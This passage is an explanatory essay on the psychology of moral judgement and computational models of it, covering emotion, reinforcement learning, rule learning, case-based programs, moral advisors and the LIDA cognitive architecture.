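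People who are easily disgusted tend to be stricter moral judges. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 in data from 72,443 people. But the correlation doesn't show which trait affects the other. Landy and Goodwin point out that strict people may pay more attention to other people's body odour or dog mess, and so feel disgusted more often.

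The failed replications do not undermine Koenigs and colleagues' findings, because those findings concern emotions about the victim. The failed replications do make modelling easier, because an artificial agent can ignore passing disgust and still agree with people almost as well. Copying the effect would also have made the agent less responsive to reasons.

### Source, perception or influence

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model of 2001 gives emotion the main role in moral judgement. In the model, a quick intuition directly causes the judgement, and reasoning usually follows to justify it. The model is social because these justifications mainly affect other people, by prompting new intuitions in them. Private reflection can also change someone's mind, but Haidt thought this rare. On this account, if Ana stops for the stranger, she does so because she feels sudden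 pity, and she gives her friend the argument about other cars afterwards.

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception. People condemned it, gave up their reasons one by one when an interviewer rebutted them, and went on condemning it. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many participants did not believe the siblings would be unharmed, so they still had a reason, which the interviewer had wrongly ruled out.

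The philosopher Jesse Prinz makes a stronger claim than Haidt. *Do we have a unified moral faculty?* (Fu, 2023) describes him as holding that moral judgements are emotional in nature. Haidt thinks an emotion causes the judgement that cruelty is wrong, whereas Prinz thinks the judgement itself consists of an emotional attitude towards cruelty. If Prinz is right, a program without emotions makes no moral judgements, even if its verdicts match people's perfectly.

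The patients seem to be a problem for this view, since they lacked normal social emotions and still judged most scenarios as others did. Prinz could answer that all six suffered the damage as adults, so they may have learned moral norms with the help of emotion and kept the norms after losing much of the emotion. The study therefore shows that people can apply moral norms with weakened emotions, but not whether they could learn them that way.

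Emotion may also be a way of perceiving what matters. *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (2023) defends this view with an example from Leo Tolstoy's life. As a young man, Tolstoy believed that social progress could justify capital punishment. Then he watched an execution in Paris, saw and heard the head fall into the box, and became certain that no theory of progress could justify it. He already knew what a guillotine does, so his new belief did not come from learning a new fact. The paper argues that his emotion made him aware of the wrongness itself. Emotions can also draw on memory, imagination and background knowledge, so they can respond to facts that nobody could see or hear.

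This account explains why emotion often seems to improve judgement, but it faces the difficulty that emotions can mislead. Seeing open-heart surgery for the first time may be as horrifying as seeing an execution, and a person needs a way to tell that only the horror at the execution is a reason to object.

The philosopher Joshua May argues in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) that moral judgement depends mainly on reasoning. This reasoning may be fast and unconscious, as when people recognise that a harm was intended, and emotions mostly influence it from outside, for instance by drawing attention to a fact. The disgust replications fit May's view well. But his disagreement with Haidt is partly about words, because what Haidt calls an intuition may be what May calls an unconscious inference. Fu notes that some researchers, including Haidt, use "intuition" and "emotion" interchangeably.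 May would count Mikhail's unconscious rules as reasoning, and those rules could produce the quick verdicts that Haidt describes.

The evidence best fits May's position, except in hard cases. When a dilemma sets a serious personal harm against a greater benefit, people's emotional response to the victim probably helps decide their verdict.

### Leaving emotion out, or adding a number

Jeremy, the program that adds up pleasure, has no emotions, so its judgements would probably resemble those of Koenigs and colleagues' patients. It would approve of smothering the baby if enough other people survived, and reject abandoning the baby to avoid the burden, because the baby has more to lose than the parent has to gain. Leaving emotion out would therefore matter mainly in 13 of their 50 scenarios. That proportion is weak evidence about everyday life, since Koenigs and colleagues did not choose their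 scenarios to be typical of it.

Models fitted to people's choices leave emotion out in a different sense. If pity leads Rosa to favour patients with children, the fitted weight on the number of children will include the effect of her pity. The model can then match her verdicts without anything that works like pity. It will go wrong when something changes her pity but not the number of children, for example if the children are grown up and have not spoken to the patient for years.

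A designer can also add emotion as a separate number. In Ana's formula, stopping scored 3 and driving on scored 4. Adding 1.5 for pity raises stopping to 4.5 and changes the verdict. But raising the value given to the stranger's need would have done the same, so the pity term is only another weight. Pity might also make Ana slow down, look again and notice a child in the back seat. To copy that, emotion would have to affect which facts enter the formula, as it does in some designs for a whole artificial mind.

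The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that military robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because they would not act from anger or revenge. But he wanted them to have a form of guilt, because guilt discourages people from repeating a harm. *An Ethical Adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a simulated armed robot that estimates the damage to civilians and their buildings before it fires, then compares the estimate with the damage it observes. If the damage is worse than expected, a guilt variable rises, and as the variable passes successive thresholds, the robot loses the use of more of its weapons.

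Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unexpected civilian casualty adds 3 to the guilt variable, and that the robot loses the use of its heaviest weapon at 5 and of all its weapons at 10. After two unexpected casualties, guilt is 6 and the heaviest weapon is unavailable. After four, guilt is 12 and the robot can no longer attack.

This is a sensible safety mechanism, because repeated surprises suggest that the robot's estimates are unreliable. It matches guilt less well. If the robot correctly predicted ten civilian deaths, the variable would not increase, whereas a soldier might feel guilty for the rest of his life. A separate component is supposed to block attacks whose predicted harm to civilians is excessive. The variable also never falls during a mission. If the robot learned that the four dead were enemy fighters disguised as civilians, the reason for the guilt would be gone, but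 the variable would stay at 12 until a person reset it.

### Gawronski's decision tree

*Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple formal model to measure what influences people's verdicts. The usual dilemmas don't separate these influences. Someone who refuses to push the stranger may be following a norm against killing, or may be reluctant to act at all. Someone who agrees to push may care about the five, or may have little regard for norms.

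The model has three parameters, each a probability between 0 and 1, and arranges them in a tree:

- With probability *C*, the person chooses whatever the consequences favour.
- If consequences do not settle the choice, then with probability *N* the person does what the relevant moral norm requires.
- If neither settles it, the person falls back on a general tendency, doing nothing with probability *I* and acting with probability 1 − *I*.

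Suppose *C* is 0.3, *N* is 0.4 and *I* is 0.6. Consequences decide 30 per cent of choices. Norms decide 40 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, which is 28 per cent of all choices. In the other 42 per cent, the person does nothing in 60 per cent of cases (25.2 per cent of all choices) and acts in the rest (16.8 per cent of all choices).

To estimate the parameters, researchers need four versions of each dilemma. The norm either forbids the action or requires it, and the consequences either favour the action or oppose it. The footbridge could be adapted like this:

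| Possible action | Norm | Consequences | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger to save five lives | Forbids | Favour | 0.30 + 0.168 = 0.468 |
| Push the stranger to save five people from bruises | Forbids | Oppose | 0.168 |
| Stop a colleague from pushing him to save five people from bruises | Requires | Favour | 0.30 + 0.28 + 0.168 = 0.748 |
| Stop a colleague from pushing him to save five lives | Requires | Oppose | 0.28 + 0.168 = 0.448 |

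A researcher who had only the four probabilities could work backwards to *C*, *N* and *I*. The first minus the second is 0.3, which is *C*. The third minus the first is 0.28, and dividing this by 1 − *C* gives 0.4, which is *N*. The second probability then gives *I*.

Traditional dilemmas include only the first version. Suppose that a drug or an injury raises the approval rate for pushing from 47 to 55 per cent. A weaker response to norms, a weaker preference for inaction and a stronger response to consequences could each produce exactly that rise:

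| | Push, five lives | Push, bruises | Stop colleague, bruises | Stop colleague, five lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| *N* falls to 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| *I* falls to 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| *C* rises to 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.38 |

The same ambiguity affects the citalopram experiment. Fewer people endorsed harm, which could reflect greater respect for the norm against harming or a stronger preference for doing nothing. Koenigs and colleagues' results are slightly more informative, because abandoning a baby to avoid a burden resembles the second version, in which the norm and the consequences both count against the action. The patients rejected such acts as firmly as everyone else. A fall in *N* or *I* should have made them more willing to accept them, so the pattern looks more like a rise in *C*. This reading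 is tentative because the two sets of scenarios used different stories, not variations of the same one.

Gawronski and colleagues also used the model to test dual-process theory. If utilitarian answers depend on slow deliberation, people who have to remember something else while they judge should respond less to consequences. In their experiments, the extra task left *C* unchanged and raised *I*, so distracted participants were more inclined to do nothing. In later experiments on passing moods, happiness lowered *N*, while sadness and anger had no significant effect on any parameter. Dual-process theorists had expected emotion to work mainly through aversion to harmful acts, which does not neatly explain why happiness would reduce sensitivity to norms.

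Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin objected in 2020 that participants may not accept a researcher's description of the norms and outcomes. Someone who doubts that stopping the colleague would really lead to five deaths may be considering consequences even though the model classifies the answer as ignoring them. The parameters also don't identify mental processes, since a high *N* could come from horror at killing or from calm acceptance of a rule. And the model could not guide an artificial agent by itself, because someone has to specify what the norm requires and which action has the better consequences.

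### Robots that only appear to feel

Arkin's variable reproduces one effect of guilt, which is to restrain later action. Human guilt is also about a particular act and victim, leads people to apologise and make amends, and hurts. A designer could extend the robot so that it recorded whom it had harmed and offered help. Each such addition would copy another function of guilt and probably bring the robot's behaviour closer to a guilty person's, but the robot would still not feel the pain. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent has to feel anything.

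The absence of emotion may also matter to people who deal with the machine. When a friend apologises, the person he hurt is reassured partly by believing that he feels bad, since feeling bad gives him a motive of his own not to do it again.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Moral Appearances* (2010) that the appearance of emotion could be enough for moral robots. He starts from the worry that, if morality depends on emotion, robots that merely follow rules would be like psychopaths, and therefore dangerous. The comparison has some basis, since Greene and Young cite a study in which imprisoned psychopaths showed weaker brain responses to signs of distress. But *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Their deficit seems to affect their behaviour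 more than their judgement.

Coeckelbergh then points out that nobody can inspect another person's feelings. We judge them from faces, voices and behaviour, and this is enough for us to treat people as moral agents. If a robot learned to produce the same appearances convincingly, he argues, we would have little reason to demand more of it than we demand of each other. Such a robot would be "quasi-moral" and could take part in social life on much the same basis as a person.

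The obvious reply is that appearances of emotion are useful because real feelings normally cause them. A nurse who looks distressed when she hurts a patient is usually more careful with the next injection, because the same feeling affects her face and her hands. People can fake distress, but it is hard to do so for years. In a robot, one program may control the face and another the needle, so a manufacturer could make the face more sympathetic without changing how the robot gives injections. The patient would then trust the robot more for no good reason.

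Coeckelbergh could answer that we should also judge a robot by how it behaves over time, as we do with people. That would eventually expose a careless robot, but a hospital's engineers would not have to wait. They could make a single variable control both the robot's expression and its caution, then check that setting the variable to zero changes both.

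## Learning from experience

An engineer has to decide what raises and lowers the variable or variables that control a robot's face and its caution. People learn much of their caution by hurting somebody and seeing the result, being scolded, or watching what happens to others. Ana's memory of the woman who stopped for her two winters ago might simply make stopping feel right, or it might give her a fact to reason with, such as how long people wait for help on that road.

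Psychologists use terms from computer science to distinguish two kinds of learning. Model-free learning values an action directly by its past results. Model-based learning builds a model of the world and uses it to predict an action's probable results. Cushman (2013) proposed this distinction as a replacement for the contrast between emotion and reason in dual-process theory. He argued that both systems must process information and attach some feeling to what they value, since knowing that five is more than one does not by itself motivate anyone to act.

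### How an action comes to feel wrong

A model-free learner needs only one line of arithmetic:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the learner's current estimate of the action's value, r is how good or bad the latest result was, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the estimate changes. The difference r − Q is the prediction error. In Cushman's example, a learner expects 1.3, receives 2.0 and moves its estimate to 1.5, so α is about 0.29.

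Suppose that Ana, aged four, pushes another child on three occasions. Each time the child cries and an adult scolds her, a result worth −4. Later she pushes a friend out of the path of a bicycle and his mother thanks her, which is worth +2. With α at 0.5, the value of pushing changes like this:

| Push | Q before | r | r − Q | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Second | −2 | −4 | −2 | −3 |
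| Third | −3 | −4 | −1 | −3.5 |
| Fourth (the bicycle) | −3.5 | +2 | +5.5 | −0.75 |

Pushing still has a negative value immediately after a push that did good. The learner also keeps no record of the crying or the scolding, so it has no information about what that value represents.

Now suppose that the bicycle never came along, and that Ana stands on the footbridge as an adult with pushing at −3.5. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) describes the decision systems as voting. Their values are added, and a logistic formula like the one for Rosa's kidney patients turns the total into a probability. If Ana's model-based system counts each life as 0.5, a net saving of four lives is worth 2. Pushing then scores 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, and if doing nothing scores 0, she will approve of pushing about 18 per cent of the time. She has no bad history with switches, so turning the trolley scores 2 and she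 will approve of that about 88 per cent of the time. The five people on the track do not appear in the update rule, so they can affect the verdict only through the model-based system, which would need a net saving of seven lives to raise the score for pushing to 0, the same as doing nothing.

Crockett adds a third influence on decisions, a reflex to hold back when something bad seems likely. Unlike a learned value, this reflex doesn't change with experience, although people can learn what to expect harm from.

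A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food will sometimes keep pressing it after eating its fill. Cushman uses this standard experiment to show that a model-free value leaves out the reason for an action, so the action can continue after the reason has gone. People do something similar. When he and his colleagues had volunteers perform pretend harms, such as shooting someone with a fake gun, the volunteers' blood vessels constricted more than when they watched the same acts, although they knew that nobody would be hurt. A judgement that comes from such a value can match what most people say about most cases of pushing someone, but it may not change when a particular push would save lives.

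Model-free values are less crude than this suggests, because each one is attached to an action in a particular context. Swinging a hammer at a nail and swinging it at a shin can have separate values. Model-free values can also change without new experience. Crockett points out that the model-based system can simulate cases and train the model-free system on the results, so Ana might weaken her aversion by thinking about bicycles.

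Both psychologists also try to explain why people judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. Cushman proposes that using someone as a means requires the sub-goal "harm a person", and people have learned that adopting this sub-goal turns out badly. Crockett thinks people stop following a branch of consequences when it reaches something horrible. Suppose that saving five people is worth 5, killing one is worth −1, and everything on a branch from the death onwards counts for half. If the switch sends the trolley onto a side track, the rescue doesn't depend on the death, so throwing it is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If the switch instead opens a trapdoor and drops a man in front of the trolley, the rescue comes after his death on the same branch, so throwing it is worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

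### Testing the account

These explanations account for results that psychologists already had, which makes them easy to fit and hard to test. Ayars (2016) raised three objections. First, experience makes many actions unpleasant that nobody considers wrong, such as clearing a blocked drain, so a moral judgement must need something more. Second, the explanation of intention rests on unsupported assumptions. Third, there is little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment judge differently when everything else is equal. The third objection seems the most serious, because a theory that traces moral judgements to experience should predict such differences.

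Experiments have since shown that people use both kinds of learning when somebody's welfare is at stake. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people trying to avoid electric shocks, sometimes to themselves and sometimes to a stranger. Participants first chose one of two pictures. Each picture usually led to its own "zone", but about 30 per cent of the time it led to the other picture's zone. A second choice within the zone then produced a shock or no shock.

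The two kinds of learning differ in how they respond to unusual transitions. If a picture leads by accident to the wrong zone and a shock follows, a model-free learner switches pictures. A model-based learner keeps the same picture because it normally leads away from that zone. Participants did some of both. On a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based), they averaged 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. The difference came mainly from trials after the stranger had received a shock, when people were quicker to abandon their choice whether the transition had been usual or unusual.

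In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues used a dilemma instead of pictures. In each of 125 rounds, 130 people directed a runaway wagon either towards a colleague working on a closed track or towards a reservoir, where it might infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2 per cent of those infected. Choosing the colleague meant breaking a moral rule to reduce the expected number of deaths, and choosing the reservoir meant keeping the rule. A faulty computer sent the wagon the wrong way 30 per cent of the time. When the computer had worked, people repeated their choice 90.2 per cent of the time after a good outcome and 87.0 per cent after a bad one. When it had failed, the figures were 88.6 and 88.7 per cent. Statistical tests found traces of both model-based and model-free learning, but the effects were small, and most people stuck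 to their previous choice. Neither experiment shows whether adults refuse to push a man off a bridge because they were scolded as children.

### Inferring how far a rule reaches

A child has to work out what a moral rule covers from the few occasions when she is told "don't!". In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues suggest that people do this using the "size principle", which also helps to explain how they learn words. The principle favours the narrower of two rules that fit the examples, because the broader one would probably have produced more varied examples.

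A new rule against getting paint on the floor might forbid only spilling paint, or it might also forbid leaving a spill that one could have wiped up. If half of all possible violations of the broad rule are failures to wipe, the probability that three observed violations are all spills is 1 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad rule. A child who sees three spills, and began with no preference between the rules, should now be 8/9, or 89 per cent, sure of the narrow one. The post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which people generalised like this. They extended a rule to other acts with other bad results, but not to cases where someone merely failed to prevent the result.

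Participants inferred rules from fewer examples than the size principle alone would predict. By that principle, one example of a spill should leave the child only two-thirds sure that the rule concerns acts, yet Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that people inferred such a rule from a single violation. They suggest that people expect a new rule to concern acts because most rules they have met do. If nine out of ten known rules concern acts, the odds start at 9 to 1, a single example doubles them to 18 to 1, and the learner is about 95 per cent sure. An innate bias could produce the same starting odds, and distinguishing the two explanations would require studying people who had grown up with different rules.

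People can use the same reasoning to work out whom a rule covers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, showed 480 adults and 120 children examples of members of one of two invented groups breaking an unfamiliar rule. Adults and children of seven or eight used the pattern of examples to judge whether the rule applied to one group or both. Children of five or six tended to apply it to everybody. At all ages, participants inferred an inclusive rule more often than an unbiased statistical learner would have.

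Cushman also argues that people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions because model-free values attach to the available actions and hardly at all to doing nothing. The two theories should make different predictions if a child's examples include many omissions. Statistical learning would produce a rule that condemns omissions, while Cushman's account implies that condemning them would still take more deliberate thought.

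The size principle can also mislead, because it assumes that the examples come from the whole range of violations. If adults scold a child for spills because spills are noisy, but not for leaving the floor unwiped because they haven't seen it, her inference is reasonable but her conclusion may be wrong.

### What an ethical expert knows

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought that moral maturity resembles skill at driving or chess. In a 1990 essay they described five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver changes gear at a set speed. With practice she also listens to the engine, and later she learns to plan a route through traffic. Then she sees at once when she is taking a bend too fast, and finally she lifts her foot off the accelerator without deciding to. A moral novice might start with the rule "never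 lie". After a few bad results she adds exceptions, and after many years she tells the truth or doesn't, as the situation requires, without consulting a rule.

They took this as a reason to reject theories that treat reasoning from abstract principles as the highest stage of moral development. In their view, someone who works out what to do from principles resembles a competent beginner. Experts do deliberate in unfamiliar situations, but mostly by examining their own intuitions.

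To support the general idea, the brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud to him. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Cushman's account suggests how such fluency could extend beyond movements. He cites evidence that model-free learning helps select which thoughts and goals enter working memory. If so, experience could teach Ana to check whether a stranded driver is hurt before she thinks about anything else, and she would not need to search a list of relevant facts.

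Chess players, though, find out when they have lost. A person who tells kind lies for forty years may never learn what harm the lies did, and the r in her update rule may be mostly other people's approval. Practice makes judgement fluent, but it makes judgement good only if the feedback was about the right things. A slave-owner with long practice could have had quick, confident and detailed intuitions about how to treat the people he owned.

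### Programs that compare cases

Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built Truth-Teller in the 1990s to imitate how experienced advisers compare one case with another. The program takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and lists their morally relevant similarities and differences, but it doesn't recommend an action. One dilemma might involve a doctor whose patient asks how long he has to live, and the other a cook whose guest asks whether the soup contains nuts. Such a program could report that both askers rely on the answer to make their own decisions, but that a lie would immediately harm only the guest.

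McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, works with rulings by the ethics board of the American National Society of Professional Engineers. The society's code requires engineers to hold public safety paramount, but this principle is too abstract to settle much about a particular bridge. SIROCCO uses the board's past rulings to link the principle to types of fact. Given a new case, it retrieves earlier cases and parts of the code that seem to apply, and a person draws the conclusion.

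Both programs come closer than a weighted sum to how professionals explain their judgements, and readers can inspect each link the programs report. But people first had to translate every case into the program's restricted vocabulary. The programs also give no verdicts to compare with human ones. If a programmer made them copy the verdict of the most similar case, that verdict would depend on how similarity was measured. Suppose Ana once broke a promise so that she could help a man who had crashed, and once kept a promise and drove past a hitchhiker. A stranger with a broken-down car resembles the first man in having car trouble and the second in being unhurt.

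### Two models that learn

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher, trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die. Each case specified who killed whom or let whom die, the motive and the result, and was labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Guarini gave the network no moral principles, but after training it classified most new cases of the same kind the way he expected.

Guarini was cautious about what followed from this in his 2006 paper. People also reconsider their moral verdicts. Someone who accepts one killing and condemns another may notice that the two cases are almost alike, look for a difference that matters, and change one of the verdicts if they can't find one. Guarini trained a further network to pick out such pairs, but thought that revising a verdict might well require something like a principle. The first network cannot correct its training labels, so if they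 mark revenge as acceptable, it will learn to classify revenge that way.

In 2017, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described a different kind of learner, one that watches what other people choose and infers how much they value the welfare of relatives, members of their own group and everybody else. Suppose a girl sees her aunt give up something worth 3 to give a stranger something worth 6. If the aunt gives a stranger's welfare a weight of *w*, helping has a net value of 6*w* − 3. Under a logistic formula, the aunt is 86 per cent likely to help if *w* is 0.8 and 14 per cent likely if it is 0.2. If the girl starts out thinking these two weights equally likely, seeing one act of help makes her 86 per cent sure that *w* is 0.8, and seeing a second makes her 97 per cent sure.

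Because the weights belong to categories of people, she also learns something about how her aunt will treat strangers. She then adjusts her own weights towards those of the people she values, while keeping them consistent with her feelings about particular individuals. A close friendship with one outsider can thus raise the weight she gives to his whole group. This model goes further than one fitted to a fixed set of answers because it describes how values might spread and change. However, the evidence for it consists of simulations, and its moral vocabulary is small. She can learn to give strangers more weight, but the model cannot represent her learning that a promise to a stranger is binding.

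### Whether moral knowledge fits into rules

Some philosophers think that all such models must fall short. John McDowell argued in 1979 that nobody could capture what a virtuous person knows in a set of rules. However carefully someone drafted the rules, there would be cases where applying them mechanically struck the drafter as wrong. McDowell describes the virtuous person's knowledge as a sensitivity to what matters in a situation and compares it to perception.

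McDowell supports this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument about rules. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, 1008, and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. His earlier answers fit his strange rule as well as they fit ours. If we explain the rule in words, he can misunderstand the explanation too. If even "add 2" depends on a shared sense of how to go on, McDowell sees no reason to expect kindness to reduce to a formula.

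Jonathan Dancy bases his view, particularism, on the claim that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but perhaps not if he stole it from a library. The pleasure an act gives somebody is usually a reason for it, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. Since any fact might change its force in this way, Dancy concludes that moral judgement doesn't depend on a supply of principles.

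The examples are a convincing objection to a weighted sum, which must give pleasure a single weight, positive or negative. They are a much less convincing objection to rules in general, because "Pleasure counts in favour unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering" is itself a rule, and a small network could learn it from a handful of cases. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have made the general point that even when reasons vary with context, principles can describe how they vary.

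Learning from cases answers part of the objection. A network such as Guarini's can apply a moral distinction that nobody programmed into it, so a machine may be able to learn people's moral rules even if they can't state them. Its success is also slight evidence against the strongest form of particularism, because a trained network is a long formula. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith similarly argued that people who learn moral words from a limited number of examples, and then agree about new ones, must have picked up some pattern.

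McDowell's argument about going on in the same way is harder to answer. Suppose every training case of killing in self-defence is labelled "acceptable", and the network is then given a case in which the killer provoked the attack to have an excuse to kill. "Self-defence is acceptable" and "self-defence is acceptable if the killer didn't engineer the attack" fit the training cases equally well. More cases would settle this question but leave others like it open. If the inputs don't record provocation, the network can't distinguish the two situations at all. People could add that input, as they could add the phone call to Ana's formula, but they would be using the sensitivity that McDowell had in mind. Large language models avoid this limit on inputs by learning from ordinary prose.

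### Advisors with fixed values

Experience keeps changing people after a machine has learned from them. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral advisor that would take a user's moral principles, gather the relevant facts, and tell her what those principles require. It would have no emotions and would always give the same advice for the same inputs. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that the proposal wrongly assumes each user has a fixed set of values.

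Liu and colleagues base their case partly on the two learning systems. The balance between the systems shifts with time, experience and the complexity of the task, so the same person can weigh the same considerations differently on different occasions. They conclude that a user is never free of such influences when she enters her "true" values. Events also change people, sometimes overnight, and they mention watching the video of George Floyd's murder. A user might eventually update her settings, but by the time she notices that her values have changed, she may have acted on outdated advice. Even the basic limits that experts would build in have exceptions, since "Avoid all violence" would forbid tackling an armed attacker.

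An obvious reply is that an advisor's purpose is to make judgements more consistent. Someone who judges her employees more harshly when she is tired wants advice that doesn't depend on how tired she is. Liu and colleagues consider this reply but doubt that the aim is feasible. They argue that any mental picture of an event is simpler than the event, and that no objective standard makes one picture better than another. They add that an external device can't change how the brain forms these pictures.

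This answer is inadequate. A shopping list keeps people from forgetting the milk without altering their memory. Similarly, an advisor could point out that the user forgave the same mistake last week and let her decide whether anything is different now. Some descriptions of a case are also surely worse than others, such as one that leaves out the victim.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that particularism fits human psychology better than a fixed framework does, because it lets the relevance of a feature vary. That is right about variation between cases. But particularists hold that a reason's force changes because something else in the situation is different, so their view does not justify reaching opposite verdicts about an identical case on different days.

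An advisor that learned continually would avoid the criticism that it is static, but it would carry some risk. If it treated each accepted recommendation as a reward and each rejected one as a punishment, it would be a model-free learner of what pleases its user. Liu and colleagues warn that such a system could confirm or even strengthen the user's existing biases.

### Telling change from noise

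An advisor should therefore follow some changes in its user's values and ignore others. Whether it could tell them apart is partly an empirical question. Boerstler and colleagues had found that people's answers to repeated kidney cases varied over two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study to find out what kind of variation this was. They used much the same design but described each patient by eight features, and their results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions.

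On the repeated pairs, participants departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Agreement between models fitted to a person's separate sessions fell slightly as the time between the sessions grew (the rank correlation was −0.12). The researchers then divided people at the median on both measures:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
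|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Similar | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Steady | Different | 49 | Relied on fewer features |
| Unsteady | Similar | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unsteady | Different | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability isn't just noise, because people were less consistent on pairs that were difficult for them, when they used more features, and when they took longer. The first finding doesn't rule out noise, because someone who applied a fixed weighted sum with a little random error would also waver most when two patients scored almost the same. The shifting weights in the last group should be interpreted with similar caution. The measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise, and Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to single sessions differ somewhat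 even for a perfectly consistent chooser.

The researchers found better evidence of real change by training a model on one session and testing it on later ones. If Rosa answers one question in ten at random, the model's error should be no worse next week than tomorrow. In the group that was unsteady on both measures, the error grew with the number of questions since training for three of the four sessions used, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance for the other. Something about these people was changing, though it could have been their attention as well as their values. Overall, a small neural network fitted to each person made errors about 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the steadiest one.

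The people who came to rely on fewer features are just as hard to interpret. Perhaps Rosa weighed all eight facts at first and ended up considering little except waiting time. She may have been tired, in which case an advisor should keep to her earlier answers. Or she may have worked out over 200 decisions what she cares about, in which case it should follow the later ones. Programmers can give recent choices more weight or treat odd choices as errors, but they have to know which situation they are in, and Rosa's clicks would be the same in both. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of learning from choices alone. Their study also covered only days, whereas people's larger moral changes can take years.

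They recommend asking people for their reasons. That would help, but being asked can change people's answers, as it did for some participants in the earlier interviews by Keswani and colleagues.

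## Combining the parts in one cognitive architecture

To handle Ana's case as she does, a robot would need to notice the stranger, remember the promise, have something that works like pity, reach a decision and learn from the result. A programmer would have to connect these abilities, which researchers usually study separately. In 2010 Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, argued that trying to build such a machine shows how fragmentary the models of human ethical behaviour are. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) similarly argues that scholars had championed reasoning, sentiments, intuitions or a moral grammar, but very few had considered how all of these work together.

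An engineer building a moral robot has to combine faculties that psychologists can study separately, such as intuition and eyesight. Even with excellent moral rules, a robot won't stop to help someone if it can't recognise that they are in trouble. Wallach concluded that the field needed a comprehensive model of how people arrive at satisfactory moral judgements, although he didn't think machines had to copy human faculties to behave well.

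His argument is convincing for a robot that must act on its own, but less so for narrower jobs. A program that compares kidney patients can take its facts from hospital records. Cousins and colleagues' model predicted about 90 per cent of a person's choices without any perception, feelings or memory of past events.

### A moral decision in LIDA

Wallach and his co-authors worked with LIDA, a cognitive architecture from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis. A cognitive architecture is a computational design for a whole mind, in which perception, memory, emotion and decision interact. LIDA follows Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run unconsciously at the same time and compete for attention. The winning content becomes conscious, meaning that all the other processes receive it.

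LIDA repeats a short cycle of sensing, attending and acting. Wallach and colleagues use the example of an employee who is tempted to copy expensive photo-editing software from the office to a home computer. With a few details added, the first cycle might go like this:

1. Perceptual memory recognises the program on the office screen and activates a pleasant feeling linked to it.
2. These contents enter a workspace, where they call up related memories, such as a weekend spent struggling with a worse program.
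3. Small pieces of code called codelets assemble a model of the current situation. Other codelets each put forward a portion of it for attention, and strong feelings help a portion to win.
4. The system broadcasts the winning portion, which here is the idea of copying the software. Procedural memory, which stores actions with their contexts and expected results, puts forward the actions that fit.
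5. The system selects one action. In this case the action is internal, and it starts a deliberation.

A cycle takes roughly 300 milliseconds, and because cycles overlap, a person could go through five to ten a second. On this account, people make nearly all their moral decisions in a single cycle. An employee whose licence allowed a second installation, and who had often made one, would copy the software without inner debate. People usually start deliberating because a situation seems new.

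The debate uses roles taken from the psychologist William James. A proposer brings the idea of copying to consciousness, and a timer starts. Because the employee associates copying with stealing, the idea retrieves the rule against theft from memory. An objector brings the rule to consciousness and stops the timer. A supporter adds that most of the work would benefit the company, and the timer restarts. If it runs out before another objection appears, the employee will almost certainly copy the software.

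Two mechanisms make an endless argument less likely. An idea loses strength each time it reaches consciousness, and each new timer is a little shorter. If each timer were 20% shorter than the one before, for example, the first five might last 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 seconds. An objection that takes five seconds to come to mind would stop any of the first four timers but arrive too late to stop the fifth.

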